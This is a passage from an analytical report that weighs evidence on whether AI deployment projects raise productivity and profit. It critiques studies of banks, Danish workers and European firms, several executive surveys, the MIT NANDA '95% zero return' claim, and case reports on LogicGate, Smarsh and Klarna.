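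If θ is 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by about 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26%, and adding more code beyond that doesn't raise it further. A client that went from twice as much code to ten times as much might pay for five times as many tokens and get about 4% more finished work.

The model overstates the limit, because developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Demirer advises companies to find where people spend too much of their time and use AI there, MIT Sloan reports. A custom project could have an advantage over a general tool here, because its engineers can redesign the approval step as well as the drafting. Whether they do depends on what the client asks for. A project judged by its number of drafts or commits can meet its target while approval remains as slow as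 before.

Some bottlenecks come from how a company is organised. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that adopting AI doesn't guarantee higher productivity, and name five factors that can shrink or cancel the gain:

- how the company arranges authority between AI specialists, managers and the people doing the work
- how well staff can do the work without AI, which affects whether they notice its mistakes
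- how quickly different people learn to use it
- whether staff have good reasons to use it properly
- whether managers can change the company's targets to suit what AI does well.

Cho and colleagues represent the first and fourth factors as fractions between 0 and 1 and multiply them to get a company's overall effectiveness at using AI expertise. A company that scores 0.7 on each would get only 49% of the benefit its AI experts could otherwise provide. Sending in more forward deployed engineers would increase the expertise but not the fraction the company can use. They offer no new data and no way to measure either fraction, so their argument explains how problems can compound but doesn't estimate how much companies lose.

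### Profit at American banks

Company accounts include costs, most of which output records leave out. Using data on 809 American banks, *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) estimates that adopting generative AI cut banks' return on equity (profit as a share of the shareholders' money in the business) by 4.28 percentage points. The average bank in the data earned 10.8%, so a fall of this size would remove about two-fifths of its profit.

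Kikuchi used synthetic difference-in-differences. The ordinary version of the method compares adopters with the plain average of non-adopters, which can mislead if the two groups were already on different paths. The synthetic version gives each non-adopter a weight, so that the weighted group's results follow those of the adopters as closely as possible before adoption. It also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict later results. The estimated effect is:

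(adopters' later result − their weighted earlier result) − (comparison group's later result − its weighted earlier result)

The method is good, but the 428-point estimate is not reliable. It comes from only 46 of the 809 banks, 10 of them adopters. Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter once its filings with the US financial regulator contain a term from a list that includes "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor" as well as "ChatGPT". A bank can mention these things without using generative AI, or use generative AI without mentioning any of them.

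The timing also does not fit the explanation that the cost of adoption hurt results. In Kikuchi's quarterly results, adopters did worse than the comparison group before they first mentioned AI, then improved in the quarter when they mentioned it. If the method had worked, the two groups would have differed little beforehand. Kikuchi suggests that the banks were already paying for preparations, but the data do not include AI spending.

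The size of the effect is hard to believe too. The paper also estimates that return on assets fell by 0.46 percentage points. At a bank with $5.8 billion of assets, the median in the data, that would mean about $27 million less profit a year. Few banks of that size are likely to have spent that much on generative AI in 2023.

More likely, something else hurt these banks. Kikuchi dates AI adoption from the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and depositors pulled money out of other regional banks. If the ten adopters were more exposed to that crisis than the comparison group, the method would wrongly attribute their losses to AI. A second model in the same paper finds that adopters had slightly higher returns, by 0.42 percentage points. Neither figure is a sound basis for a client's forecast.

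### Working hours and pay in Denmark

Danish payroll records provide more reliable evidence on the narrower question of whether employers have turned time savings into lower labour costs. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots can assist, including accountants, customer support staff and software developers. Their latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and used difference-in-differences to compare workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that didn't.

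Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots had changed neither earnings nor recorded hours by more than 2% on average, even at workplaces that encouraged their use, provided a company version and trained staff. At these workplaces, 93% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 28% used one daily. About 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet staff numbers and total wages at these workplaces changed no differently from those elsewhere.

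Employers therefore saved little money by cutting labour. Most users (85%) said they spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks existed only because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. About 17% of chatbot users had taken on such tasks where employers promoted chatbots, compared with 8% where employers didn't.

These companies may have produced more with the same staff and become more profitable. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't test this because their data on companies' finances ended in 2022. A small time saving would also have been hard to see in the payroll records. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saved at 3%. If employers had turned half of that into shorter hours, hours would have fallen by 1.5%, which is too small a change for the newer version to rule out. The records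 also end in December 2024, before companies began using AI agents widely.

### Productivity at European companies

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper by Aldasoro and co-authors for the Bank for International Settlements, gives the most encouraging result. It covers more than 12,000 companies outside finance in the European Union and the United States, and estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% in the short run. Employment didn't fall, and wages rose.

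The researchers matched each European company with similar American ones and used the American companies' rate of AI adoption to predict the European company's. They did this because well-run companies may adopt AI sooner, so a simple comparison would have mixed the effect of AI with the effect of good management. A European company's management can't affect how many of its American counterparts use AI. The method could still mislead if these kinds of company were becoming more productive for another reason, such as better ordinary software.

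Labour productivity is output per worker, not profit. The researchers attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning companies gave each worker more equipment, software or other capital. If a company produces €100,000 of value per worker a year, a 4% gain adds €4,000 per worker. Some of that goes to employees in higher wages, and the rest has to pay for the extra capital before the owners gain anything.

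Most of the gain went to medium and large companies. The researchers also find that investing in software, data and training helps companies benefit from AI, which supports the vendors' argument that access to a model isn't enough. But companies can make those investments with their own staff, so the finding doesn't show that they need a vendor's engineers.

Industry figures are consistent with this, though they are weaker evidence. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in *Mind the Gap* that productivity has grown faster in recent years in industries that use AI more, and that the difference is similar in Europe and the US. They don't claim that AI caused the faster growth.

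### Who adopts AI and what they buy

Companies that adopt AI early usually already had advantages. Using American job advertisements, Schubert (2026) found in *Organizational Technology Ladders* that companies under more pressure to offer remote work during the pandemic later adopted generative AI faster. An extra 10 percentage points of remote jobs in a company's hiring in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of its advertisements mentioning generative AI by about 0.4 percentage points in the next two years. The shift to remote work had led these companies to hire more people with technical and managerial skills.

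Companies with those skills might have become more productive even without AI, so comparing them with other companies can make AI look more effective than it is. They may also get more out of the same system. Even if a vendor correctly measured the results with its first clients, those results could be a poor guide for a company with old software and few engineers.

Most of these records also don't separate custom projects from subscriptions. OpenAI's logs cover a subscription product, and the software studies cover coding tools that any company can buy. The Danish surveys identify workplaces with a company chatbot, which may be a standard product. A custom system costs more to set up and does a narrower job, so it could be either more or less profitable than the averages suggest.

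### The productivity J-curve

Researchers often explain weak early results with the productivity J-curve, an idea that Humlum and Vestergaard credit to 2021 work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. To use a major new technology well, a company has to clean up its data, retrain staff and redesign how they work. It pays for this before it sees the benefits. Ordinary accounts record most of this work as a cost and don't count the resulting skills and processes as assets, so measured productivity dips before it rises, forming a J on a graph.

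Computers followed a similar path. Businesses invested heavily in them from the 1970s to the 1990s, and the gains came later, alongside new skills and ways of working. But a failed project also starts with costs and no gains. In the invented example below, two projects have the same total results for two years.

| Project | Item | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow success | One-off costs | −$1.0m | −$0.7m | $0 |
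| | Value minus running costs | $0 | +$0.4m | +$0.9m |
| | Total | −$1.0m | −$0.3m | +$0.9m |
| Failure | One-off costs | −$1.0m | $0 | $0 |
| | Value minus running costs | $0 | −$0.3m | −$0.3m |
| | Total | −$1.0m | −$0.3m | −$0.3m |

In the second year, a client can tell a successful project that is still making a loss from a failing one by separating one-off costs from running costs. The successful project already produces more value than it costs to run and makes a loss only because of the remaining training and redesign, while the failing project loses money every time someone uses it. Tokens and routine human checking are running costs, because the client will pay for them as long as the system operates. Counting them as investment would make a failing project look like a successful one at the bottom of its J-curve.

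A staggered rollout can also test whether gains are delayed. If they are, the branches that started a year earlier should be about a year further along the curve. If those branches are doing no better than the newest ones, waiting longer probably won't help. A second project should also cost less than a similar first one, since the company can reuse its data connections and trained staff. Schubert's findings suggest that this kind of reuse happens, because companies' investments in remote work seem to have made generative AI easier to adopt.

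As with a pilot, the client should decide beforehand how large the early loss in a J-curve may be and when results should improve. Without such limits, a J-curve could explain almost any result. Kikuchi uses the J-curve to explain why banks' returns fell before the banks mentioned AI, and why adoption appeared to reduce their returns. Humlum and Vestergaard say only that their results are consistent with a J-curve. The Danish employers they studied had invested in training and oversight without any visible change in pay or hours. Without data on profit, it is impossible to know whether gains were still to come or the employers had bought something of little value.

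How long a client should wait for gains also depends on the kind of work. At the software company that ordered a doubling, developers' output was about 32% higher three months after they started using AI, 27% higher after six months and 41% higher after nine. Output did not dip at first, though the company still had to reorganise its reviews. A client whose coding project has produced no extra work after a year therefore has little reason to expect a late recovery. A project that replaces an insurer's whole claims process could reasonably take longer.

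## Surveys of executives

Company records rarely show how AI affected profit, so researchers have also surveyed executives. In the most careful survey, about nine in ten executives report no effect on productivity. Consultancies get more positive answers, partly because they ask looser questions. There is very little evidence for the famous claim that 95% of organisations got no return from AI. Nearly all of these surveys group custom systems with subscriptions and older kinds of AI, so they provide only indirect evidence about deployment projects.

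### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Three central banks and an Australian university run the panels. In the American and British panels, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm who they are and don't pay them. These practices help keep out impostors, who can enter paid online surveys of executives in large numbers. Sales and employment growth in those two panels has also closely followed the national figures over the past decade.

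About 69% of the firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US. The researchers defined AI broadly to include robots, self-driving vehicles and machine learning for data processing. Only 41% of firms used language models to generate text, so about four in ten firms that used AI did not use it for that purpose.

The researchers asked executives how AI had changed the volume of sales per employee over the past three years. Executives could choose no effect, a rise or fall of less than 5%, or a rise or fall of more than 5%. On average, 89% chose no effect, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The researchers counted changes of less than 5% as 2.5% and larger ones as 7.5%, and estimated that AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over the three years.

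Some executives could hardly have reported an effect, because 31% of the firms didn't use AI. Even if all of those firms reported no effect, about 84% of the firms that used AI also reported none.

These answers don't rule out real gains. An executive who suspects a gain of half a per cent may well choose "no effect". Many firms had also used AI for only part of the three years, since the share of British firms using it rose from 61% to 71% during 2025. Sales per employee also misses some savings. If a company cancels an outsourcing contract because AI can do the work, its profit rises but its sales and staff numbers stay the same. The measure can also overstate AI's benefits, because it excludes what the AI costs.

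The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, 2.3%. Of all the executives, 60% expected no effect on productivity. American employees who answered the same questions expected a productivity gain of 0.9% and thought AI would increase employment.

Yotzov and colleagues show that executives' past forecasts of their own companies' sales and employment were informative. In one panel, firms that predicted 10 percentage points more sales growth than others went on to grow about 5 points more. But executives have much less practice predicting the effects of AI. They used it themselves for only about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% didn't use it at all.

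The answers date from November 2025 to January 2026, before the large deployment units launched and several generations of stronger models came out, so they are a poor guide to what a system installed in late 2026 can do. The researchers plan to repeat the survey twice a year, which will show whether the expected gains occur.

### Perceived productivity and revenue in American companies

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found somewhat larger gains. They surveyed 734 American financial executives near the end of 2025 and measured productivity in two ways. One was to ask directly how much AI had changed output per worker. The other was to ask how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and then calculate:

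implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

Executives' estimates implied that AI raised revenue per employee by an average of 0.6% in 2025, and their forecasts implied a gain of 1.8% for 2026. These figures combine the estimated effects on revenue and staffing, so a 1% increase in revenue and a 0.5% cut in staff imply a 1.5% gain.

Executives reported larger gains when asked directly. In each of four broad industry groups, the gain they perceived for 2025 was close to the gain implied for 2026 and very roughly three times the gain implied for 2025. Baslandze and colleagues think this probably reflects a delay before better work raises revenue, as in the productivity J-curve.

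The delay is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it, because the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives. Those who overestimate AI's effect on output today may also overestimate next year's revenue. Staff may also have saved time that never turned into extra sales. Both measures are opinions. Even for the revenue-based one, executives have to guess how much of a change in revenue AI caused. The researchers acknowledge that optimism and different readings of the questions could affect the answers.

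Most of these companies were buying something much smaller than a deployment project. The median company with at least 500 employees expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, a tenth of the $3 million build cost in the earlier hypothetical example. The median smaller company expected to spend $12,500. Subscriptions, services and training made up 54% of spending at large companies and 65% at small ones. But about 30% of large companies planned to spend more than $1 million, so some may have been paying for custom work.

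A company can recover the cost of cheap AI tools with a small rise in sales. The median large company planned to spend $258 per employee. If it has sales of $300,000 per employee and keeps 20% of each extra sale, a 0.43% rise in sales would recover that money. On the same assumptions, a company with 1,000 employees that bought the $3 million system would need sales to be 5% higher for one year, or about 1.7% higher for three years, to recover the price, before any running costs. Even if the executives are right about their gains so far, a custom system would have to produce considerably larger ones.

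Companies that used AI to develop products or reach customers reported larger gains than others. Those that wanted to cut labour costs showed no clear advantage. This could be a bad sign for deployment projects, many of which automate existing work such as answering complaints. But the measure favours uses that increase sales and leaves out savings on outside suppliers.

### Why the two surveys differ

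American executives in the four-country survey reported an average gain of roughly a quarter of a per cent over three years. Those in the financial executives' survey implied more than twice as much for 2025 alone. Several differences in method could explain this:

- Yotzov and colleagues asked one question about sales per employee, while Baslandze and colleagues calculated the gain from separate answers about revenue and employment. An executive might credit AI with some extra revenue but not think of it as higher productivity.
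- The four-country survey counted the largest gains as 7.5%. The other survey had a category for gains above 10%, which the researchers counted as 15%.
- Baslandze and colleagues left out executives who answered "not sure". If those executives had seen little change, omitting them raised the average.
- They also added financial executives from a professional association, Nasdaq and Duke University's alumni, who may differ from the executives in the central bank's panel.

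Company size is a less likely explanation, because the 2025 average was 0.6% whether or not it was weighted for size and industry. The disagreement is also small in dollar terms. For a company with $100 million in sales and no change in staff numbers, it is the difference between about $250,000 and $600,000 of extra revenue.

### The claim that 95% of organisations got no return

A much bleaker figure spread in August 2025, when Estrada (2025) reported in *Fortune* that only about 5% of AI pilots rapidly increased revenue. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project that develops technology for AI agents to find and work with each other. *The GenAI Divide* also claims more broadly that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI.

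MIT NANDA's own figures don't support this. It reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated a custom or task-specific tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. As Wiblin (2026) points out, 5 successes out of 20 pilots is a success rate of 25%.

That rate is very uncertain too. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. (*Fortune* gave larger numbers: 150 interviews and 350 employees.) If the 5% came from the interviews, as Wiblin suspects, it represents about three organisations. The sample wasn't random, but even in a random sample of 52, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

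The MIT report counted a tool as successful if users or executives had remarked that it caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A project that saved slightly more than it cost could fail this test, so failing didn't necessarily mean zero return. Werbach (2025) makes this point in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* and finds no other support in the report for the claim of zero return. But a tool could also pass because users or executives said it helped, without any evidence from the accounts, so Wiblin goes too far when he concludes that a quarter of custom applications rapidly turned a profit.

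MIT NANDA also reported that tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves, a result that helps companies selling deployment projects. Elsewhere, it gives almost the same two figures as shares of all deployments. Supplying two-thirds of the deployed tools doesn't establish the partners' success rate, which also depends on how many projects they started, and the researchers admit that they lacked precise data on this. If the success rates were 67% and 33%, the overall rate should also lie between them, not at the 25% in the earlier figures.

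The researchers add that companies choosing outside partners may differ from other companies in skill or willingness to take risks. So even a real difference in success rates wouldn't show that hiring a vendor caused it.

They also had an interest in the result. According to Wiblin, all four worked on AI agents or agent frameworks, and their report recommends such technology, including NANDA's own, as the remedy for failed projects. Fortune (2025) saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results but advised readers to consider the source.

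The interviews are more useful as examples of what can go wrong. One lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a tool for analysing contracts, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it towards what she wanted. For her drafting, the custom tool should be compared with a $20 monthly subscription. Another interviewee, the chief information officer of a financial company, expected the cost of switching to become prohibitive once staff had trained a system on their workflows.

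### What the consultancies found

PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 4,454 chief executives for its annual *Global CEO Survey* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations. Both firms gave more weight to answers from countries with larger economies.

| | PwC | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
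| Who answered | Chief executives in 95 countries | Executives, managers and other staff in 97 countries |
| Dates | 30 September to 10 November 2025 | 4 May to 8 June 2026 |
| Subject of the question | Changes in revenue and costs due to AI in the past 12 months | Whether AI use had contributed to operating profit |
| Benefit reported | 30% higher revenue, 26% lower costs, 12% both | 37% some contribution to profit |
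| Other results | 56% neither benefit, 22% higher costs | 6% at least 5% of profit, and "significant" value |

PwC's figures imply that 44% of chief executives saw higher revenue, lower costs or both. This is compatible with the four-country survey, in which 89% saw no effect on sales per employee, because a chief executive who credits AI with a few extra sales can report higher revenue to PwC even if the company hired people to handle those sales. PwC's figures don't show whether the benefits exceeded the cost. Almost as many chief executives reported higher costs from AI as reported lower costs.

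In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents who used AI at work said it made them more productive, compared with the 37% who reported any contribution to profit. At least some of the people judging profit probably had little access to the accounts, since 28% of those who answered the question about their own productivity were midlevel managers or had no management role.

The share reporting that AI contributed to profit barely changed from the previous year, at 37%, and the share with the largest gains, 6%, did not grow. Yet more organisations had expanded AI across the business, and 60% of respondents expected to increase spending on it. Vendors' revenue can therefore rise without more clients reporting that AI adds to their profit. At some companies, a small contribution may still have become somewhat larger, which the 37% figure would not show.

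McKinsey's survey also gives a reason to distrust forecasts. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had. The executives who predicted a 1.4% productivity gain could also be overestimating how quickly AI changes a company.

Surveys that define success more broadly find more of it. *The AI Value Levers* (2026), a paper published by Harvard's Belfer Center, compares several. In a 2025 survey by the Wharton School and a marketing consultancy, 74% of respondents reported a positive return on generative AI. One of the survey's researchers told the paper's author that these answers were best seen as reflecting the "vibe". Stefano Puntoni, another Wharton researcher, told Big Technology that MIT NANDA had used a much stricter definition. Wharton's definition included benefits such as individual productivity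 and employee retention, which can improve without the company earning more.

The consulting firm Deloitte reported in January 2026 that 40% of companies had cut costs with AI and 20% had raised revenue, but it did not report the size of those changes. Deloitte, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) all asked about AI in general, so a profitable forecasting system could count as a success even if the company's language models had achieved nothing. In BCG's survey, most of the applications that respondents named used older predictive AI.

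### What the publishers sell

PwC, McKinsey, Deloitte and BCG all sell advice or technical work on AI. As investors in the OpenAI Deployment Company, McKinsey and Bain & Company also have a stake in how much deployment work clients buy. Axios's generous interpretation is that the consultancies will learn more about OpenAI's plans and pass this on to clients. McKinsey and BCG had already agreed in February to help promote OpenAI's platform for AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). Tinkoff and colleagues don't mention McKinsey's investment in their report on the survey.

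A consultancy can win more work by reporting that most companies are struggling with AI and a few are doing very well, because the struggling ones may pay to learn how the others did it. It therefore doesn't necessarily gain by exaggerating how many companies profit. PwC and McKinsey both report this pattern, with leading groups of 12% and 6% respectively. The pattern may be real, since companies differ greatly, but the firms' advice deserves more scepticism than their percentages.

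PwC advises companies to deploy AI across the whole enterprise instead of running isolated projects, and links to the MIT NANDA report beside that advice. PwC found that companies with both higher revenue and lower costs had used AI more widely. These companies may have expanded AI because it was already working, or they may have better managers. PwC adjusted for industry, size and location, but acknowledges that its method identifies a cause only if nothing else affects both results.

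The most successful companies in McKinsey's survey were nearly three times as likely as the others to have fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI. That group contains only 92 respondents, and the same person reported both the redesign and the profit, so an executive who is proud of a project may exaggerate both.

About 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Among the most successful group, the share was nearly half. This seems to conflict with MIT NANDA's claim that bought tools succeed twice as often as those built in-house, although coding agents improved greatly between the two surveys. A client that can build a simple system itself may not need a vendor's engineers, but it will still pay for model usage.

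### What executives can know about their own returns

Executives can usually find out what their company spends on AI, whether it has cancelled an outside contract and how many people it employs. But they can't see what sales or profit would have been without AI, and the effect on a whole company is often too small to stand out.

Suppose a company's growth in sales per employee typically varies by about 5 percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI adds 0.6 points. Even if the company knew its normal average growth exactly, it would need more than 250 years of results to distinguish the effect from chance. Its chief executive could honestly answer "no effect" while AI was earning the company a good return, or credit AI with a gain that had other causes.

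A single project is much easier to judge. If the hypothetical company from earlier handled a random 5% of its 500,000 yearly cases without the AI system, and the cost of a case typically varied by $10, its executives could measure the average saving per case to within about 13 cents after one year, instead of guessing whether the system saved labour.

None of these surveys distinguishes executives who ran such a test from those relying on an impression. In McKinsey's survey, the most successful companies were twice as likely as others to have a defined way of measuring AI's impact. Measurement may have helped them drop bad projects and expand good ones. It may also have let them notice the kind of gains that other companies also made but couldn't see.

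## Case reports of custom AI systems

Single projects are easier to judge than whole companies, but published accounts of them rarely include a fair comparison. Klarna's customer service assistant has the longest public record of the three systems in the table. It has run for more than two years and probably saves the company money. The projects at LogicGate and Smarsh are newer, and it isn't clear that either was worth its cost.

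| | LogicGate | Smarsh | Klarna |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Agent that speeds up the onboarding of customers | Coding agents that write, test and check software | Assistant that answers customers' questions |
| Builder | Ode | Caylent, with AWS | Klarna, with OpenAI |
| Price | Fixed fee of a few million dollars | Not given | Not given |
| Claimed gain | Onboarding takes 90 days or less | Up to $10 million of staff capacity in the first year | Work of 853 full-time agents, $60 million saved |
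| Who measured it | Not given | Not given | Klarna |
| Comparison | 120 days before | Not given | Human agents |
| Time in use | Partnership announced in July 2026 | About a year | Since early 2024 |

### LogicGate and Ode

LogicGate sells software that companies use to manage risk and comply with regulations. Its staff must build workflows and write documents for each new customer, and it hired Ode, the Anthropic-backed firm, to help speed this up. The terms come from Le Fil IA's machine-written summary of a report by The Information, so they are less certain than a statement from either company. LogicGate reportedly paid a fixed fee of a few million dollars for an agent that cut onboarding from 120 days to 90 or less. It owns the software outright and sells it to other companies, with a public launch planned for the end of November.

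LogicGate and Ode with Anthropic gave no price or measured result in their joint announcement. *Ode with Anthropic*, a page on the jobs site Simplify, dates their partnership to 27 July 2026, so it is too early to know whether any gain will last a year.

It is also unclear how much of the gain Ode produced, because LogicGate had its own agent for similar work. In April, LogicGate (2026) announced Config Newton, which its staff were already using to set up software for customers. LogicGate's *Config Newton the World’s First Agentic GRC Engineer* gives 30 to 150 days as the historical range for this work and estimates that the agent makes it about 25% faster, the same percentage as a cut from 120 days to 90.

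LogicGate's descriptions of Config Newton don't mention Ode. If Ode built a different agent, the fair comparison is between onboarding with that agent and onboarding with Config Newton, which may already have taken less than 120 days. If they are the same agent, LogicGate was using it three months before the partnership was public, which is possible because Ode's chief executive said the two teams had worked together "for a while". But OpenAI would then earn the usage revenue, not Anthropic, because Config Newton runs on an OpenAI model.

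LogicGate's claims about Config Newton also vary. LogicGate (2026) wrote in its spring release notes that the agent helps in-house teams deploy applications 50% to 75% faster. Both figures could be right if they describe different parts of the work. If building applications takes 40% of onboarding time and the agent cuts that part by 62.5%, the whole process gets 25% shorter.

Whether finishing onboarding 30 days sooner is worth a few million dollars depends on how LogicGate earns its money. If a new customer pays $100,000 a year, starting when onboarding ends, the earlier finish brings in about $8,200 per customer. LogicGate would then need 365 new customers to recover a $3 million fee. If the agent also saves $12,000 of staff time per customer, LogicGate would need about 150. Token and maintenance costs would raise both numbers.

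Resale could bring in more. If 200 customers each paid $10,000 a year for the agent, and half of that remained after token and support costs, LogicGate would earn $1 million a year. Resale would also provide better evidence of value than LogicGate's own estimates, because those customers could cancel.

The vendor probably doesn't need model usage to make this project profitable. At Fable 5.2's list prices, the input for the 40-turn agent task described earlier costs about $1 to $13. If onboarding a customer took 100 such tasks and LogicGate onboarded 200 customers a year, the input would cost roughly $20,000 to $260,000 a year. Output would add to that, but the total would probably still be well below the fee. Wide resale could change this, because every customer that used the agent would add to the token bill.

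Owning the code protects LogicGate from paying a vendor again for the same software, but its staff may not be able to maintain the agent or move it to another model. Eddie Siegel, Ode's chief technologist, says most of the value comes from engineering the system around the model, according to MarketScale. If he is right, LogicGate should keep most of what it bought after changing models, though only a trial with a rival's model would confirm this.

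### How Ode gets paid

LogicGate's terms are typical of Ode's contracts. According to Le Fil IA, Ode works with several dozen companies. Most pay Ode a fixed fee to develop and launch a tool, which they then own and can use or resell without royalties. Anthropic's own engineering team prefers to keep the software it builds and license it to clients, and some companies have refused those terms. Under such a licence, the client could end up paying for both the software and the tokens it uses.

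Ode's clients may own their code, but Ode's engineers take what they learn to the next client. In May, Axios reported that Anthropic's venture would develop deployment "templates" to reuse at different firms. Later clients should therefore pay less for similar work, and early ones may not keep an advantage over competitors.

Fewer than 10% of Ode's clients pay performance bonuses, and Ode wants more of them to. Ode and the client negotiate the bonus after signing the contract, once an exploratory phase has produced enough data for a baseline. Waiting gives both sides better figures, but the client has less bargaining power than it had before choosing a vendor. The client should at least record the baseline itself, since Ode earns more if the starting point looks bad.

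Some Ode executives proposed investing in clients directly. Blackstone's staff rejected this and preferred bonuses, usually tied to the EBITDA of one division. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and the gradual write-off of past investments. Such a bonus gives Ode a reason to save tokens, because the token bill reduces the division's EBITDA. But if the client's accountants treat the custom software as an investment, they write off its cost over several years, so EBITDA excludes it. A project could then meet its EBITDA target every year without ever earning back the fee.

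A division's profit also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose it typically varies by $2 million a year, and the vendor earns a bonus if profit rises by at least $500,000. A vendor whose system adds $500,000 has about a 50% chance of earning the bonus, but one whose system adds nothing still has a 40% chance. Comparing results with a held-out group that doesn't use the system would be much fairer.

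Blackstone prefers bonuses, but all of its companies that use Ode pay fixed fees, including the accounting firm Citrin Cooperman. Hyde, a rival of Ode, sends two engineers for about four weeks and charges a recurring fee for its platform, but nearly half of its contract revenue depends on results, such as meeting targets for car sales.

OpenAI has also started to let some of its largest customers pay only when its AI completes a job, such as handling a support conversation from start to finish, according to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*. TNW relayed a report by The Information without verifying it, and OpenAI has not announced the arrangement or its prices. Projects by OpenAI's Deployment Company are too recent to have a one-year record.

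### Smarsh, Caylent and AWS

Smarsh helps financial companies comply with rules about their communications. It hired Caylent, a consultancy that works closely with AWS and Anthropic, to change how it develops software. Caylent's forward deployed engineers built Anthropic's Claude Code into the whole development process, including testing, documentation and security review. The system runs on Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, so AWS and Anthropic both have an interest in how much Smarsh uses it.

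Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS Star Caylent’s FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI* that the system freed as much as $10 million of engineering and product capacity in its first year. Caylent's chief executive, Val Henderson, describes this as "saving millions of dollars". But Smarsh used the capacity for new work, so its spending on staff may not have fallen. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, $10 million pays for about 56 developers for a year. The value of their time depends on whether customers wanted what they built.

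Haranas doesn't give a price, a baseline or a comparison group, and quotes nobody from Smarsh. Suppose Smarsh has 300 developers who each use $856 of tokens a month, as developers did at the software company that ordered them to double their output. Its token bill would be about $3.1 million a year. If half of the freed capacity produced work worth what that capacity cost, Smarsh would gain $5 million, or $1.9 million after paying for tokens but before paying Caylent's fee.

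Smarsh's software also seems to have become more reliable. Automated tests covered at least 30% more of its code, and its defect escape rate, usually the share of bugs that testers miss and customers find, fell by 40%. But customers can still find more bugs if the total rises. For example, if faster coding doubled the total, customers would find 20% more bugs than before, despite the lower rate.

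The first-year figure suggests that the system lasted about a year, but it doesn't suggest that Smarsh could easily replace it. Smarsh could test this by giving the same tasks to a rival's coding agent and comparing the cost of the finished, reviewed changes. It should also check whether it now releases a larger number of useful features, since the GitHub data described earlier showed releases rising far less than code.

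Some of Caylent's other projects may save money without much continuing model usage. Anthropic reports in a case study that Caylent used Claude to cut engineering hours by 90% when it moved a database with 2,500 procedures (small programs stored in the database). Caylent also eliminated $600,000 a year in licence fees for a global software company, a saving the client can check against its old invoices.

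Once a database has moved, the client no longer needs the model for that job, but the licence saving can continue for years. At a discount rate of 10%, a saving of $600,000 a year for five years is worth about $2.3 million today, before subtracting the cost of the move and of running the replacement. Anthropic also counts usage as a success, listing among Caylent's results that more than 85% of its staff use Claude every day.

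### Klarna's assistant, 2024 to 2026

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, launched its customer service assistant in early 2024. OpenAI's case study *Klarna* lists the first month's results. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did work equivalent to 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Fortune (2024) noted that Klarna was reportedly considering selling shares to the public, which gave it a reason to publicise savings.

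The figure of 700 agents is plausible. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats take about 422,000 hours. If each agent worked 160 hours a month and, like Alibaba's agents, handled 2.7 chats at once, Klarna would have needed about 980 agents. If the assistant took easier questions that people could answer in eight minutes, Klarna would have needed about 710.

The comparison of speed and quality is weaker, because an assistant usually gets the easy questions. Klarna says its assistant matches human agents on customer ratings. Suppose customers would give human agents 4.5 out of 5 on simple questions and 4.1 on hard ones. An assistant that scores 4.1 on simple questions would match the agents handling the hard ones, but customers with simple questions would have been happier with a human agent. Klarna could have avoided this problem by sending a random share of simple questions to human agents.

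In May 2025 Klarna went back to hiring human agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to speak to a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that Klarna had "overpivoted" to cutting costs and laid off staff whose knowledge it needed. She said customers had complained of generic answers and an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna said customer satisfaction had not dropped.

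Klarna brought people back but kept the assistant. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. If Klarna saved that in one year, it saved about $70,000 per agent replaced. If $60 million is the total since the launch, the average is roughly $34 million a year, less than the $40 million Klarna had forecast for 2024.

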